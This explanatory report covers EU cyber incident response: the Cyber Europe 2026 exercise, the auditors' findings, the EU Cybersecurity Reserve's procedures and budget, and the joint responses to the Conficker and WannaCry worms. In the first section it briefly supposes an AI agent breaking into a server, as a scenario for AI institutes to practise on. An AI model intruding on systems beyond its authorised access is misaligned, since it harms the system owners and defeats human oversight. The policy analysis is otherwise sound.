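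### Cyber Europe 2026

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the EU practised for a crisis in which trains and ports across Europe stopped working properly. This was the eighth edition of Cyber Europe, an exercise series organised by ENISA. It was also the first EU-wide test of the 2025 blueprint, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026).

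In the scenario, several incidents hit rail and maritime operations in different member states at the same time. ENISA's *CE26 Player Guide* also lists digital infrastructure and public administration as targets. Railways and ports were a demanding choice because they combine modern computer systems with older industrial equipment that must meet strict safety standards, as ENISA's *Cyber Europe* explains. A responder can disconnect an infected office computer fairly safely, but disconnecting part of a signalling system may stop every train on the line.

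The simulated incidents grew from technical problems into a full crisis. According to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), participants had to analyse difficult attacks, keep essential services running and get relevant information to the right people. Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks* reports that the scenario required a response at the technical, operational and political levels. The exercise was also the first test of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private responders whom the EU contracts in advance.

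Published participant numbers for Cyber Europe 2026 differ by a factor of five. The Commission reports some 5,000 experts from the public and private sectors, EU institutions and partner countries. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports more than 5,000 participants, including people from national agencies, EU bodies, companies and European Free Trade Association countries. Switzerland's cyber centre, in NCSC's *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026), describes Cyber Europe as an exercise with around 1,000 participants. AGERPRES's *Over 950 cybersecurity experts participate in Cyber Europe 2026 international exercise* (2026), citing Romania's cyber directorate, reports over 950 people from the 27 member states, Switzerland, Norway, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The smaller figures may leave out many people who took part from their own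 workplaces, but that is a guess. The larger figure is the better guide to the size of the whole exercise because it comes from the Commission and covers both public and private participants.

A press release issued on the day an exercise ends can list who took part but can hardly show how well they did. The five thousand participants may have followed the blueprint smoothly or spent the first morning trying to find the right contacts, and either result would be valuable to the organisers. ENISA also lists building trust among the exercise's aims, which fits the history of FIRST. AI institutes could get some of the same benefit from a much smaller exercise, such as giving analysts in London, Tokyo and Paris one afternoon to work out why an agent had broken into a server.

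### The auditors' report

Three months after the exercise, on 21 September 2026, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published its Special Report 19/2026, *Detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents*. The auditors found that EU measures only partly help member states detect and respond to serious attacks, according to RTP's *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques* (2026). They blamed scarce data-sharing, weak reporting and long delays. They thought the EU cybersecurity budget they examined, which Muncaster puts at €1.4 billion, was doing some good.

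One of their criticisms concerns the hand-over in the hospital example. Muncaster writes that a lack of formally defined roles was hampering cooperation between the national CSIRTs and EU-CyCLONe. RTP credits the blueprint with largely clarifying who is responsible for what, but says that the CSIRTs network still had no formally agreed method for joint work. Both accounts can be true, because a Polish analyst could know that EU-CyCLONe deals with the consequences of an attack and still have no agreed procedure for deciding when to call it and what to send. NIS2, whose text dates from December 2022, had required the two networks to agree on such procedures.

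The auditors also found that national security laws limited what countries could share. These limits reflect the exception in NIS2, and better software would not remove them. Nieuws.nl's *Rekenkamer* (2026) reports that the auditors put the responsibility mainly on member states, which they said should exchange more information. The auditors also wanted closer cooperation to respect national powers, according to Qué!'s *El Tribunal de Cuentas Europeo insta a reforzar la cooperación europea* (2026). Meeting both aims seems hard unless governments choose to withhold less.

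Another problem was duplicated work. In 2022 the Commission set up a cyber-situation centre, with support from outside contractors, to follow threats, although ENISA was already monitoring them and building an overview of the situation. Some overlap can help, because two teams may catch each other's mistakes, but it also takes up scarce analysts. In a crisis, EU-CyCLONe might receive two slightly different accounts and have to spend time finding out why.

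The auditors also criticised the European Cybersecurity Alert System. The EU created it through the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in early 2025, so that groups of countries could pool data in shared hubs and detect attacks sooner. About 20 months later, the system was still not fully working, according to Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026). Two of the hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not begun operations because of purchasing delays. Muncaster reports that the hubs also lacked the cooperation agreements, technical standards and common way of classifying information that they needed to work together.

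That is a useful warning for AI institutes with little money. A few institutes could agree this month on how to label a report and whom to call, at almost no cost. If they waited for a shared platform, an emergency might come before they had either the platform or the agreement.

The auditors also found that nobody was vetting the organisations that received EU cybersecurity funding. They saw a risk that countries outside the EU could influence these organisations or obtain sensitive information through them. AI institutes would face a similar risk if they relied on contractors, especially contractors who also worked for an AI company under investigation.

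Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that Europe should learn from the American agency CISA, which has one system for sharing machine-readable indicators in real time and another for planning with companies and foreign partners. Faster tools would help with the hospital attack, where a Polish server address is useful in Portugal within minutes. They would help less when a ministry refuses to release the address, or when the important evidence is an analyst's opinion that an indicator can't express.

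### The plans for ENISA

On 20 January 2026, before the audit came out, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 law, along with amendments to simplify NIS2 (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2026). Under the proposed act, ENISA would do more of the practical work of incident response. It would issue early alerts about threats and incidents. It would also work with national CSIRTs and Europol, the EU's police agency, to help companies recover from ransomware, which is malicious software that locks victims' data until they pay.

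The Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would change the first step in the hospital example. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) is a copy of NIS2 with the proposed amendments marked. Under the Commission's proposal, ENISA would run a single entry point where an organisation could file the reports required by several EU laws. At present, a hospital that loses patient records to attackers may have to report the same event to both a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority, on different forms. A single entry point would save the hospital time while it is dealing with the attack, but it would also put many reports about unfixed weaknesses in one place, which would make ENISA's systems an attractive target.

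Both proposals need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. The member states would be deciding how much work to give an agency that depends on them for much of its information. If a government kept an attack secret for national security reasons, ENISA might have nothing to put in its early alert.

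## The EU Cybersecurity Reserve: responders paid for in advance

If an attack hit hospitals in five countries, the national CSIRTs would soon need more people than they could lend each other. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is meant for this situation. The EU has already vetted and contracted the private firms in it, so a government short of specialists doesn't have to find, check and hire them during an attack. The Reserve's legal basis is the Cyber Solidarity Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

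The Commission has overall responsibility for the Reserve, but in August 2025 it signed an agreement that put ENISA in charge of running it. ENISA had already run a forerunner, the Cybersecurity Support Action, under which it hired firms to test the defences of organisations in the member states, train their staff and help them during attacks. For one round of contracts, it divided the work into 28 lots so that firms could bid for the countries they knew (ENISA, 2024). The Support Action wound down as the Reserve became fully operational at the beginning of 2026, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

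### A request from Poland

Suppose that by noon on Wednesday, two days after the Polish hospital found its records locked, the Polish CSIRT has no specialists left to send. Requests to the Reserve can come only from national CSIRTs and cyber crisis authorities, from CERT-EU on behalf of the EU institutions, and from similar bodies in a few non-EU countries, so the hospital can't apply itself. The Polish CSIRT sends its request through Poland's single point of contact, a liaison office that NIS2 requires every member state to have. Poland must also tell the CSIRTs network about the request, so the other teams learn that Poland is short of specialists.

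The incident must be at least "significant", meaning serious enough that the hospital has to report it under NIS2. This threshold is much lower than the one for a large-scale incident. The victim must also work in one of the critical sectors that NIS2 lists, so an AI developer as such would not qualify.

The request has to cover four things:

- the organisation affected, the possible impact and the risk of the attack spreading to other member states
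- the service Poland wants, how it plans to use it and roughly how much it needs
- the steps Poland has already taken to limit the damage
- any other help available to the hospital, where this is relevant

The third item is also a condition for receiving support. The Reserve can add to a national response but not replace it, so Poland must first take all appropriate measures of its own, including direct technical help to the hospital where relevant.

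ENISA assesses the request and has to answer within 48 hours, in this case by noon on Friday. The Act sets no deadline for the responders' arrival and only requires that firms be able to start "within a short timeframe". ENISA may be much faster in practice, since it aims to offer incident support around the clock, but a government can't count on getting help the same night.

If Greece and Moldova ask for help on the same day, ENISA and the Commission rank the requests. They consider how severe each incident is, what kind of organisation it affects, how much harm it could do, whether it could spread to other countries and what each government has already done to respond. Organisations that NIS2 classes as "essential" have priority over others. If two requests rank equally, a member state goes ahead of an EU institution or a country outside the EU.

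These criteria do not include the number of responders a country has, so even a country with very few would have to base its case on the severity and possible effects of the attack. This is a little odd for a scheme based on solidarity, but it avoids rewarding governments that have neglected their own teams.

Once ENISA approves the Polish request, a firm sends a team. The Act does not name a commander for the team. The firm works under an agreement with the Polish CSIRT, which the hospital may also sign. This should leave the CSIRT in charge, but the agreement has to settle details such as who may order the team to switch off a server. ENISA prepares templates beforehand so that lawyers don't have to draft these agreements from scratch during an incident.

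The agreement must also cover liability. If the firm disconnects a server that a chain of pharmacies uses for prescriptions, the pharmacies could lose a day's business. Under the Act, the Commission, ENISA and the Polish CSIRT have no contractual liability for damage that the Reserve's services cause to third parties, which makes it easier for a government to accept help quickly. The pharmacies might still have a claim against the firm, depending on the agreement and national law, and firms that carry more of the risk may charge more.

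Everyone involved may use the hospital's information only as far as the work requires, and should apply the Traffic Light Protocol where appropriate. Within two months after the support ends, the Polish CSIRT must report on the service, the results and the lessons to the Commission, ENISA, the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe. A team in another country can then find out how well the firm performed before asking for the same kind of help.

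### How ENISA chooses the firms

A firm joining the Reserve must show that its staff are competent and independent, that it can protect confidential evidence, and that it has done similar work for national authorities or critical organisations. The people it sends must have security clearance if a member state requires it. The firm must also work in a language the user requires. In the hospital case, even an excellent analyst who can't talk to the hospital's technicians would need an interpreter for every step.

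The firms must also pass an "ownership control assessment" of who ultimately controls them. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the owners must be member states, their nationals, or entities or nationals of certain other eligible countries. The check would normally exclude the Polish subsidiary of an American security company, even if that company had the most relevant expertise. All 47 firms in the Reserve had passed, according to Poireault's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

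The EU can make an exception for foreign-controlled firms based in the EU. To do so, it must find that there is a real risk of EU-controlled firms lacking the necessary technology, expertise or capacity, and that the security risk of using foreign-controlled firms is proportionate to the benefits. In 2025 ENISA compared what users needed with what the market offered and concluded that EU-controlled firms could support the member states. That finding weakens the case for an exception, although a survey of firms' services can't show how many of their experts would be free during a real crisis.

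ENISA is also drafting a certification scheme for security firms of this kind. Once the scheme applies, firms in the Reserve will have two years to get certified. Certification would give users a common standard, much as accreditation did for Europe's CSIRTs.

The EU may reserve some of the firms' time in advance, which would waste money if nobody used it. The Act therefore lets users convert unused response services into preparedness work, on terms that each firm has to include in its bid. If Poland gets through the contract period without a serious attack, the firm might run an exercise for hospital managers or train the CSIRT's newer staff. The firm's people would also learn how the hospitals' systems work and whom to call there, which benefits both sides. Governments may have no hours left for an attack if they convert them too early, but if they wait too long, the firm may have no trainers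 free.

In 2025, ENISA delivered 145 services under the Support Action and the Reserve. Of these, 129 were for preparedness and 16 were retainers, which keep a firm on call for incidents. Just over half of the 145 services were penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Two member states had ENISA's contractors write or revise their national cyber crisis plans.

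### What €36 million buys

The agreement announced in the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives ENISA €36 million to spend over three years. This is €12 million a year, or an average of about €0.44 million for each of the 27 member states, although the Act gives no country a fixed share. The average is close to what ENISA plans to pay. In a 2026 call for bids, ENISA offered three firms up to €18 million over four years to cover nine member states, which is at most €0.5 million per country per year.

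At an assumed price of €1,500 a day per specialist, including travel, €12 million pays for 8,000 days of work a year, enough to keep about 22 people busy every day. Real prices may be quite different. If a typical team has ten people, the Reserve could keep two teams in the field all year for the whole EU.

Attacks aren't spread evenly over the year, so the Reserve could also spend its money in bursts. Ten specialists working for two weeks would cost €210,000. The annual budget would pay for 57 such deployments, all at once if necessary, or about two per member state. In the hospital case, two such teams for each of the five countries would cost €2.1 million, a bit more than a sixth of the budget. This seems affordable once or twice a year.

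Long deployments would use up the money much faster. Ten people working for 75 days would cost about €1.1 million, more than twice one member state's average annual share, and the Reserve could pay for only ten such deployments a year. If emergency rates were €3,000 per person per day, it could pay for only half as many.

The true figures are probably lower, because the €36 million also has to cover ENISA's work in buying the services and assessing requests. EU institutions and some countries outside the EU share the Reserve too. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), a one-page summary, adds that the 2027 end date can be extended, which would spread the same money more thinly unless the Commission added to it. EU lawmakers at one point had a larger sum in mind. A statement published with the European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2024) estimated the part of the budget that would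 fund the Reserve at about €44.5 million.

A shortage of specialists may limit the Reserve more than money does. The ten teams in the hospital case would need a hundred specialists at once, some fluent in Polish, Portuguese or Greek. The same attack might hit the firms' private customers, who would want the same people. A retainer helps only if the firm has promised to put the Reserve first and has enough staff to do so.

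ENISA has only four permanent posts for this work and fills most of the others with staff on temporary contracts, paid for under its agreement with the Commission. It complains that these contracts make it hard to hire senior people for sensitive tasks and that staff leave often, so the team spends a lot of time training replacements. A reserve of outside experts still needs a stable group inside government who know the firms and can judge a request at short notice. A small AI institute that hired outside help would need such people too.

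### Real incidents, Moldova and Ukraine

The Reserve has been used in at least one real incident. In 2025, ENISA supported the response to four incidents, three under the Support Action and one under the Reserve. It did not name the countries or the victims. Users rated the incident support 5 out of 5, which is encouraging, but outsiders can learn little from the score because there were only four cases and ENISA published no details of how quickly the firms arrived.

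The country that used the Reserve may have been Moldova. In July 2025 the Council let Moldova request support, and ENISA urgently needed firms that could help with attacks around Moldova's elections that September. Following the normal EU purchasing rules and ownership checks would have taken too long, so ENISA negotiated a contract under an exceptional procedure. The Reserve became fully operational for member states only at the start of 2026. In May 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported that Moldova was the only country outside the EU to have benefited so far (*European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*). ENISA told her news agency that it could not disclose details of services or users, so the identification remains a guess.

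Moldova was admitted in two steps. First, a Moldovan minister and a European Commission official signed an agreement in Brussels, which Moldova Live's *Moldova Will Receive Rapid Assistance in Case of Cyberattacks* describes. The Council of the European Union then permitted Moldova to receive support in its *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025), dated 14 July 2025. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), which would renew Moldova's access for a year from 15 July 2026, uses the same 2025 date. The Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) and Poireault both put the admission in 2024, which can't be right because the Act did not take effect until February 2025.

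Ukraine followed in June 2026, with the Council agreeing by the 15th to admit it after a Commission proposal in May. Natalia Tkachuk of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council told The Record (*EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*) that the country could now ask for help with forensics, response and recovery when an attack exceeded its own teams' capacity. She said Ukraine was "no longer merely a recipient" of help, because it already shares intelligence on Russian hacking methods. She hoped Ukrainian firms would eventually join the Reserve as providers. They would bring experience from years of Russian attacks that few firms elsewhere have.

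Countries outside the EU have a weaker claim on the Reserve than member states. They need an agreement with the EU that provides for access and must show that they have prepared for serious incidents. Supporting them must also fit the EU's foreign and security policy. The Council grants permission for at most a year and can withdraw it earlier. The Commission, rather than ENISA, assesses their requests and must answer "without undue delay" instead of within 48 hours. A government that is planning to rely on the Reserve could lose access for political reasons.

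A country needs contracted firms as well as permission, as ENISA's hurried search for firms for Moldova showed. In mid-2026, ENISA's *Public Procurement* listed a call for Reserve services to countries outside the EU as in progress, and a call for services to member states as open. The Reserve was operating by then, but ENISA was still arranging some of its future contracts.

Governments have been able to rehearse requesting the Reserve in the meantime. ENISA held many activation exercises in 2025, and players in Cyber Europe 2026 had to follow its standard procedure for requesting support. ENISA planned to evaluate the exercise and describe the lessons in after-action reports.

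### The Commission's case and its critics

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2023, it wanted to build up a reserve of trusted private firms gradually, using what it had learned from earlier programmes. It presented this as a matter of solidarity between member states. The practical argument is that serious attacks are rare in any one country but fairly common across all 27, so a shared pool costs less than 27 separate ones. This argument depends on attacks coming at different times, and it is weakest when one attack hits many countries at once and they all want the same firms.

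The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2023* (2023) supported the law's aim but criticised the Commission for proposing it without an impact assessment, an omission the Commission had justified by the proposal's urgency. The opinion also found no estimate of the new measures' total cost. This made it hard to tell whether the Reserve would be large enough, and the arithmetic above suggests that the doubt was reasonable.

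Several of the auditors' other objections match changes in the final law, though some led to no change. The proposal promised to answer requests "without delay" but set no time limit, and the auditors worried that replies could be slower if a request came at a weekend, for example. The final Act has the 48-hour limit. The proposal also let unused money for planned tests carry over into later years. The auditors thought only unpredictable work justified carrying money over, and the final Act allows it only for the Reserve and mutual assistance, for one extra year. They also wanted an earlier evaluation, and the first is now due by 5 February 2027.

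That evaluation has to cover the average time taken to answer requests and deploy firms, and the share of services that users converted into preparedness work. These numbers would be far more useful than the general indicator the auditors criticised, which counts the actions the EU has supported and would rise even if the Reserve's teams arrived too late.

The auditors' broadest warning was that the Act would make an already crowded system more complex. Their main concern was the new centres for detecting attacks, whose tasks overlapped with those of the CSIRTs. This criticism applies less to the Reserve, because it gives existing teams extra people and leaves those teams in charge.

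*The Cyber Solidarity Act*, a legal study of how the law's mechanisms interact with national powers over security, raises a different concern. It maintains that cooperation at EU level should be balanced with respect for those powers. The concern is reasonable, because a foreign firm that investigates an attack on a hospital or a power station learns a lot about that facility's weaknesses. But the law leaves governments a great deal of control, since support comes only on request and governments can withhold information on the same security grounds as under NIS2.

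This restraint can also harm other countries. If attackers were using the Polish hospital's computers to reach hospitals in Portugal, and Poland chose not to ask for help, the Portuguese CSIRT could not send the Reserve to Poland. It could only request help for its own hospitals and try to persuade Poland to ask for help too.

### Lending analysts and reviewing incidents

The Act also funds help between governments. If Portugal has dealt with its own hospitals and sends three analysts to Warsaw, an EU grant can cover up to 100% of the eligible costs of this technical assistance. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which manages much of the EU's cybersecurity funding, can award the grant directly, without making countries compete for it.

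In justified cases, the grant can cover costs incurred before the application, so the analysts could leave on Thursday and their office could apply the following week. This removes one possible reason for refusing to help. For AI institutes, this may be the more relevant half of the Act, because many of the experts they need work for other governments.

After a serious incident, the Commission or EU-CyCLONe can ask ENISA to review it. ENISA then works with the CSIRTs network, the firms involved and others to establish the main causes and lessons. The people it consults must disclose conflicts of interest. The 2023 proposal would also have let the CSIRTs network, whose analysts handle the attacks, request a review, but the final Act does not include that option.

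A review also needs the approval of the member states concerned. They can have their data anonymised, and the report cannot include details of unpatched weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. ENISA can publish a version of the report, but needs the states' consent to include anything not already public. These limits should make governments more willing to cooperate, but a government embarrassed by its response could block the review.

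The auditors had asked for a deadline for these reports, but the final Act sets none. At the end of 2025, almost a year after the Act took effect, ENISA was still finalising a draft of the review procedure.

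## Conficker and WannaCry: joint work against spreading worms

Long before the EU began paying responders in advance, teams had to find help while an attack was already spreading. In early 2009, volunteers organised a worldwide defence against Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. In May 2017, another worm, WannaCry, spread worldwide within a day, and people improvised much of the response. Global Security Mag's *WannaCry Ransomware Outburst* noted at the time that both worms exploited flaws in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had issued patches for these flaws four weeks before Conficker and eight weeks before WannaCry, but many owners hadn't installed them.

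### Blocking Conficker's domain names

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008. It joined each infected computer to a botnet, a set of machines that an attacker controls remotely. Every day the machines generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's author could reach the botnet by registering just one of those names.

Researchers soon worked out how Conficker generated the domain names it contacted for orders, so they could calculate the list for any future day. If they registered every name first, the worm's author could not use the domains to send orders, and infected machines would contact a sinkhole, a server that records which machines connect to it. The researchers could not tell the machines to delete the worm, because the author had used encryption to stop anyone else from taking over the botnet.

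The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. The company kept control of the domain names for about two weeks, then ran short of money, and the criminals got their botnet back.

The fullest account of what happened next is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members of the group. At first, a few researchers bought Conficker's domain names one by one. On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, set up a mailing list. Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, to help block the worm's domain names. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request but agreed, which removed much of the cost that had stopped FireEye.

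The main participants met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, at a conference on the security of the domain name system that happened to be taking place. Three companies managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz between them, so only a few people had to agree. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. The organised response had taken more than ten weeks to start, and defenders had that much time only because Conficker's author was slow to use the botnet.

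A second version of the worm, released in December, added domain names ending in .cn, so the group also needed China's cooperation. Members expected this to be difficult to get, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday ended. They kept the data from their sinkhole to themselves, and attempts to share it with the United States caused conflict. The group put its own sinkhole data on servers at Georgia Tech, a university that competing security companies could accept as neutral. Some companies still restricted how others could use their data.

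Conficker's author responded in late February with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than a hundred endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. SRI International, a research institute, published a first analysis by 8 March. Several members said this work would have come far too late if it had taken six months.

The group now had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all of them in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. It sent each registry a briefing on the threat and what to do about it. Some registries wanted a court order before they would block a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated. On 1 April the group had blocked all the names, and the worm received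 no new orders.

By then the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, too many to make decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group had split in mid-March into six subgroups for management, malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, cleaning infected computers and public relations. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the split was necessary, and many wished they had done it sooner. However, the subgroups didn't always tell each other what they were doing.

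### The limits of a volunteer effort

On 10 and 17 March, volunteers forgot to register two of the worm's domain names, and some infected machines used them to upgrade to Conficker C. (Elsewhere the study counts three missed names.) The volunteers had missed very few of the at least 8,000 names generated since the group's announcement, but a single miss was enough for the worm's author to distribute the upgrade. Members blamed human error, saying the volunteers had other full-time jobs and little time to check the lists. They later recommended hiring two or three staff to manage the daily work.

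Blocking domain names was also only a partial defence against Conficker C, because infected machines could pass updates directly to each other. About a week after 1 April, the worm's author used this route to install a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software. The Conficker Working Group's claim to have kept the author from controlling the botnet is therefore stronger for the earlier versions than for C. Even for the earlier versions, it is hard to know how much credit the group deserves. The Rendon Group observed that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard, and nobody had publicly identified the author, so any explanation is a guess.

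Members were much harsher about the effort to clean up infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried one of the first two versions. To clean them, the group would have had to persuade internet providers and millions of owners, many of whom used pirated copies of Windows, and it had no authority over any of them. As long as the machines remained infected, somebody had to keep registering domain names every day, and some national registries eventually refused to continue with the names for Conficker C.

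The group couldn't give its own members orders either. One member said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because they would have quit. Tasks that took more than a few days tended to get lost. Many members had prepared for a short fight and burned out. One member thought Zeus, another piece of malware, had grown so big partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

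The study lists thirty member organisations, and none is a national CSIRT. Staff from US-CERT, the American government's team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Members complained that governments took information and gave little back, although the US government did help pay for SRI's research. Some found their work copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. The copying annoyed them and was also dangerous, because an analyst who saw an unchecked finding repeated in a government briefing might mistake it for independent confirmation.

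The group could start quickly once it decided to act because most of its core members already knew each other. One member estimated that 80 to 90% of the names would be the same on any similar effort. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also calls trust a critical element. This reliance on trust fits the history of FIRST, but it also meant that useful people outside the circle stayed away. A researcher who joined more than a month late explained that "nobody invited us".

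### WannaCry's first four days

WannaCry was ransomware that spread without anyone clicking on anything. It used an attack method that hackers had apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher for the security company Kryptos Logic, gave the best account of the first day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written under the pseudonym MalwareTech. The times for the health service come from the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

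At about 9 a.m. British time on Friday 12 May, infected computers began trying to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. An hour later Hutchins looked at the threat-sharing platform of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and saw a few ordinary reports of ransomware. English hospitals began reporting problems in the late morning, and the emergency team at NHS England, which oversees much of the health service, first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m.

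When Hutchins came back from lunch at about 2:30, the platform was full of reports from hospitals. He doubted that so many people had opened a bad email at the same moment, so he suspected a worm. Another researcher, known as Kafeine, helped him get a sample. He ran it on a test machine, saw it contact the unregistered domain and promptly bought the domain to use as a sinkhole. This was routine for him, as he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

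Buying the domain stopped WannaCry from locking more computers wherever the worm could reach it, but nobody knew that yet. Hutchins tweeted that the worm was scanning for other machines and asked whether anyone could confirm it. An analyst at Talos, a security research group, asked for his sample but couldn't get it to do anything. Hutchins was too busy keeping his servers from overloading to find out why.

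At about 6:23 p.m. Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other domain names. Five minutes later the employee reported that registering the name had triggered the encryption of everyone's files. Kafeine then sent Hutchins a tweet by Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, who had reached the opposite conclusion. Hutchins tested it himself. The worm did nothing while it could reach the domain, and it locked his test files when he cut the connection. If he had believed the employee and taken the domain down, he would have restarted the attack.

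The domain name had acted as a kill switch. Hutchins thinks the attackers included it in a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, because some test systems respond to requests for any domain as if it existed. The National Audit Office says the kill switch was activated on Friday evening, but Hutchins says he registered the name that afternoon and understood its effect only in the evening.

**Saturday 13 May.** Hutchins stayed up all night helping the FBI and Shadowserver warn victims outside Britain, and sent data to the NCSC so that it could warn British victims. The NCSC helped ensure nobody mistook his sinkhole for a criminal server. Meanwhile, other attackers were flooding the sinkhole with traffic, which could have disabled the kill switch. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a review of the first two weeks, the company's staff kept the servers running with help from the hosting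 company OVH, and had backup from companies such as Cloudflare and Amazon.

Defenders normally block domain names connected with malware, as DomainTools explains, but blocking the kill-switch domain would let WannaCry lock their files. SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes warnings about attacks, told administrators that weekend to keep the domain reachable or set up a substitute inside their own networks. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked it anyway, according to Kryptos Logic. Sharing the domain as an indicator of compromise without explaining its function was therefore dangerous, especially if the recipient's system blocked suspicious names automatically.

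**Sunday 14 May.** New samples with different kill-switch names had appeared, and researchers registered those names too. These versions spread very little, and Kryptos Logic thought somebody had simply edited the original program. The Hacker News (2017) reported that French authorities, apparently acting on their own, seized at least six servers of Tor, an anonymity network that WannaCry used to reach its controllers. By the evening, 44% of family doctors' practices in England had installed the necessary patches.

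By Monday 15 May, health service staff had worked through the weekend because they feared a second wave when people switched their computers back on. That day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the company had registered another kill-switch name, which was receiving about one connection a second. NVISO (2017), a Belgian security company, warned the same day that the kill switch didn't work on networks that reached the internet through a proxy, an intermediate server common in large organisations, so patching those networks was still urgent. The NCSC's advice, which Get Safe Online reposted, was to install the patch or, failing that, to switch off the old file-sharing protocol or block its ports.

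EU member states also used the CSIRTs network to exchange information about the attack. This was the first time they had done so for any incident, according to a Commission note published as the Council of the European Union's *Cybersecurity* (2017). ENISA set up a taskforce to support them and analysed the worm. ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) estimated that the attack had affected about 190,000 computers in more than 150 countries, and reported that member states were following operating procedures they had developed with the agency. Europol published advice for victims and shared it with cybercrime specialists through a secure platform. These efforts helped countries understand the attack and warn the public, but the Commission's note credits an individual researcher with limiting the attack's impact.

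### Who was in charge of the health service's response

England's health service had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but had never tested it locally. When the attack came, hospitals didn't know whom to tell. Some called NHS England, some called the police, and others called NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. on Friday but didn't decide to lead the response until 6:45 p.m., after Hutchins had registered the domain name.

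WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked computers at 34 of them. Many of the other 46 were disrupted because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The National Audit Office found that trusts did this on their own initiative because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. Poor coordination therefore contributed to the disruption.

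The shutdowns also cut trusts off from the people trying to help them. NHS England and NHS Digital emailed every trust on Sunday to advise against paying the ransom, but some of the emails never arrived. Senior managers used the telephone, while other staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. WhatsApp wasn't an official channel, but trusts and national bodies said it worked well.

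NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, excluding repeat visits, and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients had urgent cancer referrals cancelled, and five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients. These figures understate the damage because the health service didn't count cancelled appointments with family doctors or calculate the cost of the disruption.

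Extra staff arrived quickly. NHS Digital sent 54 people to hospitals, and NHS England's IT team came in voluntarily, although it had no on-call rota. Most of the help seems to have depended on goodwill rather than a plan. A weekend of voluntary help was enough because the worm had already weakened.

### The lucky find and the shared work

The kill switch saved far more computers than any other measure in those four days. Kryptos Logic estimates that WannaCry locked a few hundred thousand systems before the switch took effect, and that over the next two weeks the switch kept 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections from locking more. The company benefits from a high estimate, and the figure depends on assumptions about how many machines shared an internet address and how often people restarted them. *WannaCry* (2017), the company's end-of-year review, reports about 900 million blocked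 attempts by December, but this total counts the same machines many times.

Kryptos Logic objects to calling the find an accident, since looking for unregistered domain names was Hutchins's job. That is fair, but he did not know what registering this one would do. If the attackers had left it out, the same work would have produced only a map of infections.

Sharing information sped up the discovery of the kill switch and kept it useful. Hutchins learned from the NCSC's platform that the attack was serious, and Kafeine helped him get the sample. Huss's tweet corrected a mistake that could have been disastrous. Huss and the Talos analyst were studying the same worm, so someone else would probably have registered the domain name before long, but WannaCry spread so fast that even a few hours' delay would have mattered. Afterwards, the NCSC, the FBI and Shadowserver turned a list of addresses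 into warnings that victims could use. Kryptos Logic says the data reached the British and American authorities through relationships it already had.

Within a week, three other researchers, Adrien Guinet, Matthieu Suiche and Benjamin Delpy, had pooled their skills and found a way to recover locked files, Fortune (2017) reported. Delpy worked on it at night, after his day job at the French central bank. The method worked only if the victim hadn't restarted the computer since the infection, so it helped far fewer people than the kill switch, but finding it took much more cooperation.

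As with Conficker, none of this fixed the vulnerable machines. WannaCry was still spreading at the end of the year, and a new worm without a kill switch could have used the same flaw.

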